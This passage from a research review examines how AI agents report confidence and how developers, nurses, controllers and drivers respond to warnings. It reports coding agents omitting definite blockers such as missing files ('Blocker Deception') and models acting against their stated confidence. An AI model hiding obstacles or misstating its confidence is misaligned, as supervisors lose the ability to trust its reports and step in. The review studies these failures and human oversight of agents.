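| Confidence after training, with the effect of step number and length removed | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Training made the reports much more informative, but in two of the three settings, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success better than the trained reports did. Successful runs end when the agent completes the task, while failing runs continue, so late steps mostly belong to failures. In the live ALFWorld tests, about 20% of runs succeeded but only 6% of steps belonged to successful runs, which implies that successes were about a quarter as long as failures. A supervisor could get much of this information by timing the run. The last row of the table is therefore the fairer measure of what the reports add, and its values are still well above the untrained model's 0.48 to 0.53.

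In the live tests, Hathidara also looked at the first three steps alone, where the step number is almost no help in predicting success. Four versions of the training raised the AUROC for these steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, without reducing the agent's success rate. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, between 56% and 66% came from successful runs, compared with 49% before training. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of that improvement came from the agent, whose average confidence had been 48%, learning that success was rare.

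The early gain came from recognizing which tasks the agent would fail. In ALFWorld, training did not make confidence any better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. Most developers give an agent one attempt at each task, so they could still use this kind of forecast to decide which jobs to do themselves from the start. It would be much less useful for spotting that a promising run has gone wrong.

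In TextWorld, training helped tell attempts at the same task apart during the first three steps, but the benefit disappeared over the full run. The live WebShop test was inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded. In a smaller ALFWorld test, a 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 0.03. These experiments don't show that the method works for the far more capable agents that developers use.

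### Agents that do not act on their doubts

A supervisor may assume that an agent that keeps working is fairly confident. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models acted in line with their confidence. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which are now old.

In one test, the models gave their confidence about future events and then bet on the same events at the odds of a prediction market. No model's bets matched its stated confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their stated confidence more often than not. In another test, the models could use a search tool that always returned the right answer, but were told to use it only when unsure. Most used it somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some, search use was unrelated to confidence. In a third test,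 a user told the model its answer was wrong. Models sometimes abandoned answers they had been confident in and defended ones they had doubted.

Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. The average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, which is a rough estimate because it comes from seven models.

Barkan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, since their models accepted and declined work roughly as a rational agent with the same estimates would. The difference may lie in how the researchers asked. Barkan and colleagues asked for the estimate and the decision together for each offer, so the model could see its own estimate when it decided. Pal and colleagues asked for confidence in a separate conversation for their search test. In their betting test, the models saw the market's odds only when they bet, and those odds may have changed their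 estimates, even though the prompt told them to follow their own beliefs.

This suggests that a product should ask for the confidence report immediately before a consequential action and use ordinary software to enforce the rule for handing over to a human. If the agent reports 40% confidence before it deletes a folder, the software can pause it and call the developer, regardless of what the agent would have done next.

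### Doubt that disappears between components

Many agents consist of several components that pass work to one another. Suppose a search component looks up which release of a library removed a function. It finds conflicting pages, chooses version 3.2 with 60% confidence, and passes only "3.2" to a coding component. The coding component writes a fix that has a 90% chance of working if the version is right. If the fix always fails when the version is wrong, its overall chance of success is 54%. But because the coding component never received the search component's confidence, it may well report 90% to the developer.

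Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, use the term "confidence laundering" for the loss of information about uncertainty when one component of an agent system passes a result to another. Components usually exchange outputs such as a search query, a command or a filled-in form, which look the same whether the choice behind them was certain or nearly a coin toss. A tidy format can even make a doubtful result look verified. More accurate uncertainty estimates for each step will not help if components don't pass them on with the results.

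Kaddour and colleagues recorded a similar case, in which the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the reviewer estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting and could not look it up. The reviewer of the finished patch did not receive that warning. It found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Keeping the lower of the two estimates for every task reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude.

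Shi and colleagues propose the more elaborate remedy of passing on part of the model's internal numerical state along with the result. They argue that a single percentage cannot show whether the doubt concerns the user's intention, the evidence or the choice of tool, which call for different responses. In a small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, internal states revealed the model's uncertainty better than its answer, a score or a written explanation did. However, the researchers defined uncertainty by how much the model's repeated answers varied, and the internal states came from that same model. The experiment therefore does not establish that passing on internal states would prevent failures in a long task.

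They also acknowledge that people cannot easily read internal states and that many commercial systems do not expose them. A human supervisor would need something plainer, such as "The version number is a guess because two sources disagree." The developer could then see what to check and how worried to be.

### Obstacles the agent leaves out

An agent can also fail to mention a definite obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its two new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

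Failing to disclose an obstacle is a different fault from poor calibration. An agent that cannot find a customer file might write its analysis from other sources and report 60% confidence. If 60% of such analyses are acceptable, the agent is perfectly calibrated, but the developer still does not know that the file is missing. Neither ECE nor AUROC would detect the omission. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes, under deceptive interactions with users, a test in which the search tool is broken. The company thus classes this behaviour with honesty rather than forecasting.

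The remedy is also different, because an agent needs good judgement to estimate its chance of success, while a missing file usually leaves an error message in the record of the run. A coding tool could list every failed command beside the agent's summary instead of relying on the agent to mention it. The added instructions helped, which suggests that the models often had the information and left it out. Such an omission can be serious because a developer who hears about a missing file can often take over for a minute, supply it, and let the agent carry on.

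## Experiments with people who read a language model's stated uncertainty

An agent that honestly reports its doubts may still get no help if the developer misreads the report, or understands it but accepts the work anyway. Researchers have studied both problems by showing people a language model's answer with some sign of its uncertainty and recording whether they believed, checked or replaced the answer.

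### What "possible" means to different readers

Ulmer and colleagues cite judgement research, including a study by Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Suppose an agent writes, "It's possible that this fix will break the login page," and its developers should step in when the chance of failure exceeds 30%. A developer who reads "possible" as 17% will let the fix through, while one who reads it as 89% may redo the whole job. Developers applying the same threshold can therefore respond differently to the same report, even if the agent always uses the word in the same way.

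Context also changes what a word means to the same reader. Wallsten and colleagues (1986) found that people interpret the same phrase as a higher probability when the event it describes is common. "Likely to fail" may therefore sound less alarming from an agent that rarely fails. If the agent already considered its good record when choosing the phrase, the reader would count that record twice.

Readers can also count the stakes twice. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) found that people read "possible" as more probable when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. The cost-loss rule already accounts for a larger loss by lowering the threshold for taking over. With a takeover cost of 2, doubling the loss from 20 to 40 cuts the threshold from 10% to 5%, so a developer should still not take over at a 4% chance of failure. If the agent describes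 that chance in words and the developer reads them as 8% because the stakes are high, the developer will take over needlessly.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers that opened with different phrases. They relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, too few to show that "pretty sure" sounds weaker than "fairly sure". People clearly distinguish doubt from confidence, but a designer can't count on them to notice smaller differences in confidence.

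Percentages remove some of this ambiguity. Ulmer and colleagues report that listeners tend to prefer them, although speakers tend to prefer words. But people also disagree about what a percentage measures. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about confidence displays for chatbots. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or how much of the answer came from the source it cited. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

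A developer could take "85% confident" to mean that a patch will probably work, that 15% of it is wrong, or that nobody needs to test it. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but the readings would lead developers to act differently. A product could avoid the ambiguity by spelling out the claim, for example "about 85 of 100 fixes like this one passed review", if it had the records to support the figure.

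### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of phrasing a hedge. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard without help. Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right for four of the eight questions. One of these three groups saw only plain answers. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

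| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Correct answers | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (out of 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the system (out of 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more questions correctly. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer people accepting wrong answers. The averages in the table imply that agreement with wrong answers fell from about two-thirds to about half, while agreement with right answers stayed at roughly 95% or above. With impersonal hedges, agreement with wrong answers comes to about 60%. These are rough estimates because the averages come from separate statistical models.

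The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges can't have helped people by showing which answers were wrong. People who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, but they were about equally accurate on both (76% and 74%). Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer.

That extra care helped because the AI was wrong half the time. People without the AI did as well as any other group and finished faster than those who saw plain answers. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly have prompted needless searches, and people might eventually have learned to ignore them.

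The evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones is also limited. Compared with plain answers, only first-person hedges significantly changed people's agreement with the system and their accuracy. But when Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to use the system that said "I". A company that chose its wording by customer satisfaction might therefore reject the version with better evidence that it reduces mistakes.

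### Longer explanations and higher confidence

When a model doesn't hedge, readers have to infer its confidence from the rest of the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this with 301 people and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia.

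The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were worse at telling them apart, with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the token probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

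In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in stated certainty raised people's confidence in the answer. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". With GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones; their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

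This is a concern for coding agents, which often end a job with a long summary. A developer may find "I'm fairly sure this works" more reassuring when four paragraphs of reasons follow it, even if the reasons are unsound. A tool could reduce this risk by showing the confidence report first and hiding the explanation until the developer asks for it.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's actual confidence. They kept only the cases in which a low-confidence answer happened to come with "not sure", a high-confidence answer with "sure", and so on. With these matched explanations, people's estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. The gain could be larger in practice, because these participants had also seen many mismatched phrases and had no reason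 to learn that the wording was informative.

Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also had to choose an answer. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates but did not make these answers more accurate. Participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. In terms of the threshold rule, their interventions made slightly more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, so even a perfect warning would have had little value unless they could find the right answer. A developer who knows the code is in a much better position to do that, but one who supervises an agent working in an unfamiliar programming language may not be.

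### Wording that raises trust

In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest when the model expressed medium uncertainty, whether or not its advice was accurate.

The result is useful mainly as a caution against choosing an agent's wording by how much people like it. It does not justify making an agent always sound moderately unsure, because its reports would then be the same for successes and failures, like those of the flat agent in the ten-run example. If people trust medium hedging regardless of accuracy, it also raises their trust in bad advice.

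Confidence displays had only small effects in the largest of these experiments. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Most versions included a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about how far sources agreed, but some had only source icons or no indicator.

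Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same small amount, although one of the wrong answers recommended a starting dose five times too high. The type of indicator had small effects on trust, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, trust then rose by an average of 0.45 for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones.

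Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err towards low confidence, because people lost more trust when a confident answer proved wrong. Ulmer and colleagues describe similar findings about human speakers, who lose credibility when they are confident and wrong. But in Warren and colleagues' study, the combined effect of stated confidence and correctness accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in how trust changed, and trust may have fallen further after confident errors partly because it started higher. The advice also doesn't account for the harm of needless doubt. A developer who sees 30 low-confidence labels a day can grow tired of them, which wouldn't show up in people who see only one screenshot.

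The participants only rated the chatbot and didn't have to act on its answer, so the experiment can't show whether a low-confidence label leads to more checking. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of their least common ways of checking an answer.

### Marking doubtful words or steps

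A single confidence level for a whole answer doesn't show where the problem might be. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed displays help. They gave 192 people with experience of language models, but no medical job, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong, and could open the links in an answer or search the web. There were 48 people in each of four groups:

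- The first group saw no uncertainty.
- The second saw a bar with one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer.
- The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty percentage.
- The fourth saw doubtful words shaded red, with darker shading for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

| | No display | Whole answer | Arguments | Single words |
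|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Correct answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in their own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Marking single words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points whether the answer was right or wrong, and people's accuracy did not improve. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks give local reassurance. A reader who sees a few red words may conclude that the unmarked ones are safe to trust. But the shading showed only how likely the model was to choose a different word, so a false claim can go unmarked if the model was very likely to choose those words.

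Marks based on other information may work better. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment on code completion by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2025), in which highlighting the code programmers would probably need to edit helped them finish faster.

The diagram of arguments did not change people's agreement with the AI, but it reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for those with no display. They also reported basing their answers on the AI more often. Twelve people in this group explained why they had not checked answers, compared with five who saw one percentage and four who saw shaded words. One of the twelve wrote that the tool had summarized "all key information".

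The uncertainty display may have caused this by making people complacent. They may have treated studying the diagram as checking the answer, even though both came from the same model. If the model gave a wrong answer with low uncertainty, the diagram was unlikely to reveal the mistake, while an outside source might have. People took about as long to answer as those in the other groups, which fits the idea that they spent time on the diagram instead of on other sources.

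Other results suggest that the diagram did not make people complacent. People who saw it were less confident in their own answers than those with no display, and no less accurate. They also searched selectively, on 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. People with no display searched on 34% of questions overall, and how often they searched did not depend significantly on whether the AI was right. The diagram may therefore have mostly prevented searches that would have confirmed a right answer.

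The checks participants skipped may not have been worth making, because the questions were so hard that checking seems to have helped little. One participant who reported verifying answers carefully got only half of them right. In easier work, where a check usually finds the error, the same drop in checking could do more harm.

The experiment also needs repeating, because it compared three displays with no display on ten measures, and one or two of those 30 comparisons would probably reach the usual level of significance by chance. The displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the uncertainty, as well as in how much detail they gave. The diagram may have reduced checking because it laid out the reasoning clearly, and it might have done so even without percentages.

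### Acceptance after a clarifying question

An agent can also reveal uncertainty by asking a question. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions affect the way people review the result. Each of the 180 participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each decision had three firm requirements. One of the assistant's three plans met all of its requirements, and the other two each broke one. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant followed their choices. The other half received a plan straight away.

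In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the participant wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. A faulty plan matched that preference but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the plan | 81 s | 55 s |
| Accepted correct plans unchanged | 61% | 76% |
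| Accepted faulty plans unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check. They accepted more plans, both correct and faulty, and the gap in acceptance between the two barely changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them). The shaded words had also raised acceptance without making people better at spotting faults.

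Most of the extra faulty plans that people accepted had the fault in a part the assistant had asked about. After questions, people accepted 60% of plans with a fault in one of those parts and 43% of plans with a fault elsewhere. They pointed out the fault in 23% of cases when it was in one of those parts, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a question and answer can make a topic feel settled. But the paragraphs on those topics also matched the participants' stated preferences, which may have made them look right, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

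Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the plans fitted people better. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of plans to 11%. Whether asking questions is worthwhile overall depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If 90% of plans were correct and the same rates applied, asking questions would lead people to accept, unchanged, about 14 more correct plans and about one more faulty plan in every 100. In the experiment, where two-thirds of the plans were faulty, the extra faulty plans people accepted outnumbered the extra correct ones.

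Devin's confidence rating raises a similar concern. A developer's answers to Devin's questions can move a task's rating to green, so the developer could be reassured both by the higher rating and by the feeling that the agent has understood. A coding tool could counter this by automatically checking the finished work against every stated requirement, starting with those related to the questions.

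Participants did not always act even when they noticed a problem. After the researchers had explained the faults, participants said they had noticed 162 of the 360, but they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of those cases. Where they had only suspected that something was wrong, they had left it unchanged in 90% of cases. People may misremember what they noticed once they know the answer, but the 90% figure suggests that vague doubt rarely leads to action. A confidence report that only makes a developer uneasy may also fail to prompt action unless it specifies what to check.

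### From judging an answer to taking over a task

Most participants in these experiments judged one finished answer at a time and could replace it with a click. None had to take over work in progress. A developer who takes over from a coding agent has to find out what it has already changed, decide which parts to keep and continue from there. People who readily reject a doubtful answer might therefore still hesitate to take over from an agent whose work they doubt.

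The participants also had plenty of time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, those who saw AI answers took about two minutes per question, and nothing else needed their attention. Warren and colleagues required people to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, and Zheng and colleagues required at least 20 seconds of review. A busy developer can approve a fix in two seconds, and may weigh the agent's wording no more carefully than hurried drivers weighed the car's accuracy in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

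These experiments also did not measure long-term effects. Participants saw between one and 40 answers in a single session, which is too short for the alarm fatigue that might develop over months of work. The wider field of human-AI collaboration has the same gap. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, and only 11 covered more than one episode.

The AI systems in these experiments also made errors far more often than many supervisors would tolerate. The AI was wrong on half the questions in the two medical experiments, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 did little better on the questions that Steyvers and colleagues selected. Such frequent errors gave people good reason to stay alert, as they did in the driving simulators.

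The experiments may underestimate how much confidence reports can help, because most participants knew little about the subject and often couldn't correct an answer they had rightly come to doubt. An experienced developer can run the code, read the failing test and fix the fault, so a justified doubt is more useful to them.

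## How supervisors respond to warnings in everyday use

Nurses, air traffic controllers, drivers and developers deal with automated warnings in their work. Records of that work can capture habits that take months to form and choices made when mistakes have real consequences, which a single laboratory session cannot. But the records don't show what would have happened without the warning. If a nurse silences an alarm and the patient stays well, the alarm may have been needless, or the nurse may already have dealt with the problem. People also choose how they work, so experienced users of a system may differ from new ones for reasons other than experience.

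### Hospital alarms that need no action

Alarm fatigue is best documented in hospitals, where bedside monitors sound an alarm when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a set limit. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* distinguishes actionable alarms, which need a clinician's intervention or input, from nonactionable ones, which report the patient's condition correctly but need no intervention. A brief dip in blood oxygen often causes a nonactionable alarm, so an accurate monitor can still interrupt a nurse unnecessarily.

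Most hospital alarms need no action. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues) covers 24 observational studies, in which the share of alarms that were actionable ranged from less than 1% to 36%. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that less than 23% of alarms in intensive care are actionable. Many alarms are false. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from a group of 461 intensive-care patients and judged about 89% false.

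Intensive-care nurses face an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, according to research cited in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*. A nurse who looks after two patients and spends one minute on each alarm would spend 21% to 56% of their time on alarms. Any single alarm may justify a one-minute check, but no nurse can continue to check every alarm for that long.

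In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms and silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off the rest. If no more than 36% of alarms are actionable, these nurses could in principle have responded to every alarm that mattered, but the percentage does not show which alarms they missed. Paine and colleagues also found two studies in which nurses who had heard more alarms took longer to respond. Alarm fatigue would explain this, but so would a heavy workload, since nurses who hear more alarms may also have sicker patients.

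The US Food and Drug Administration linked 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004 to neglected alarms, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. Such counts include only the deaths that somebody connected to an alarm, and they do not measure how many patients alarms saved. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review, found no universally accepted definition of the condition, which makes it hard to tell deaths due to fatigue from deaths due to short staffing.

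Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms by widening the limits or by making the monitor wait before it sounds. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* covers 565,413 alarms from a neonatal unit in Kenya, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented all of those and left about 73,500, but it would also have made every alarm for a lasting problem 30 seconds late.

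It is less clear whether patients benefit. Paine and colleagues reviewed eight studies of ways to cut alarms and considered wider alarm limits and alarm delays promising but unproven, partly because most studies changed several things at once. Training seems to help only modestly. After nurses received a manual on managing alarms, their effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

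False alarms do not always cause a cry-wolf effect at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed 495 alerts warning US controllers that two aircraft might come too close together. About 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

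This differs from Dixon and colleagues' laboratory finding that students responded much more slowly to true alarms when many other alarms were false. The students had to interrupt another task to check an alarm, whereas controllers watch aircraft on radar as their main job, so they often know about a conflict before the system flags it and can judge an alert quickly. Easy access to the evidence also nearly removed the cry-wolf effect in Manzey and colleagues' chemical-plant experiments.

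A false conflict alert is also easier to forgive than a random false alarm, because it may concern two aircraft that really are converging, one of which the controller already plans to turn. A collision could kill hundreds of people, so a controller has good reason to look even when a real conflict is unlikely.

The study's sample of 495 alerts could easily miss a lapse that happens once in several thousand, and centres differ in traffic and staffing as well as in their false alerts. Still, the study suggests that supervisors who are already following the work can tolerate many false warnings. A developer who reads along as an agent works is in a similar position to a controller, while one who does something else until the agent calls is closer to Dixon and colleagues' students.

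### Drivers who get used to partial automation

A driver using Level 2 automation is supposed to watch the road continuously. But as drivers get used to the system, their attention tends to fall, and texting and other distractions increase, according to field studies cited by Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) in *Design intent gets lost in translation*. In one of those studies, Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed 20 drivers for four weeks. By the end, drivers with a system that kept the car centred in its lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

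Growing trust is one explanation, but some drivers misunderstand the system from the start. Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners of partly automated cars. Many of those whose systems required hands on the wheel thought they could drive hands-free for long periods.

Cars use reminders to counter inattention. In a month-long field study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot on for about 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention reminders. They usually responded within seconds. As the weeks passed, they let fewer reminders escalate to a stronger warning, but they also spent more time looking away or with their hands off the wheel around the time of a reminder. They seem to have learned to do what the reminders required without paying more attention to the road.

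About half of the reminders came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. The car issued reminders under a fixed rule about steering, regardless of how likely it was to fail, so drivers had no reason to treat a reminder as information about the road.

### How often developers approve what an agent asks to do

Coding agents leave unusually detailed records because their logs store each request, action and reply. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned these requests off entirely in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

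Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong, which would resemble the air traffic controllers' behaviour.

The figures fit that account but don't establish it. Users who have switched approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead, so interruptions would rise even if people objected to the agent's actions no more often than before. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and those who reach 750 sessions are presumably the ones who found the agent useful.

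Users who keep the approval requests approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is not evidence of carelessness, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. In a more informative test with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

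Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like alarm fatigue developing within a session, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been readier to approve from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a file was destroyed. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. But the effect is large, and developers' own accounts are consistent with it.

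In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly less likely to do this than the others (61% compared with 67%). Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do it than those who knew of none (70% compared with 43%). This gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

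### Why approval requests differ from confidence reports

A permission prompt appears because of a rule, such as "ask before running any shell command", so the agent sends the same prompt whether its chance of error is 1% or 60%. Such prompts do little to distinguish successes from failures within the same type of action, and a user who sees dozens of them learns that nearly all are safe to approve. A confidence report, by contrast, should appear or change because the agent has doubts about this particular run.

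We therefore can't use the 97% approval rate to predict how developers would respond to "I'm only 40% sure this command is safe." The rate does suggest that if an agent expressed doubt before nearly every step, and the steps nearly always turned out fine, some users might switch the reports off, as many have done with permission prompts. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

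People appear to pay more attention when a request gives them something substantial to decide. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of the plans. Plans are probably wrong more often than single commands, because they involve many choices that depend on the user's preferences, and rejecting one early wastes little work. For the same reasons, the start of a task may be a good time for an agent to report its confidence. When Wu and colleagues asked developers when they wanted an agent to check in, 65% cited changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% cited ambiguous instructions. A rule based on the stakes can cover the first case, but the second requires the agent to notice its own doubt.

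### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests the agent has some sense of when it might go wrong. But its questions are useful only if they come at the right moment, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong points.

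Many of the agent's stops have little to do with confidence. Claude stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21%, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. In another 12%, it stopped to request missing access, such as a password, which an agent can be certain it needs.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer questions than Anthropic did. In almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The gap with Anthropic's figure surprised the researchers. Their sample consists of open-source developers who adopted a logging tool early, and most of the sessions come from later in 2026, so both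 the users and the software differed from those in Anthropic's study. The two teams may also have counted questions differently.

In these logs, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns. Baumann and colleagues observe that agents rarely signalled uncertainty, so users typically had to find errors by inspecting the work.

When agents do reach out, timing affects whether developers respond. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five working days. An assistant in their code editor offered unrequested advice on code quality at three moments:

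| When the assistant offered advice | Offers | Developer opened the advice |
|---|---|---|
| After the developer saved a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% |
| When the developer's request seemed ambiguous | 35 | 46% |
| After the developer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% |

Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit, and one developer compared these offers to advertising. Offers prompted by an ambiguous request are the closest to a report of doubt, because they appeared when software classified the request as lacking information. Developers opened nearly half of these, but there were only 35, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%.

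Response rates stayed stable over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that the offers kept their value. However, the number of active users fell from 18 to eight in that time. If the developers who found the offers annoying left first, the rates could have stayed level even while the average developer grew tired of them. Five days is also short compared with the months over which Claude Code users changed their habits.

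An agent that followed the cost-loss rule would weigh the chance of failure against the cost of interrupting the developer. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) compared the public documentation of five widely used coding agents and found none that described a meaningful interruption cost. People who build these agents could start with a simple version of the rule, such as having the agent save minor doubts until the next set of changes is finished and interrupt immediately only before an action that is hard to undo.

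### How rarely developers take over

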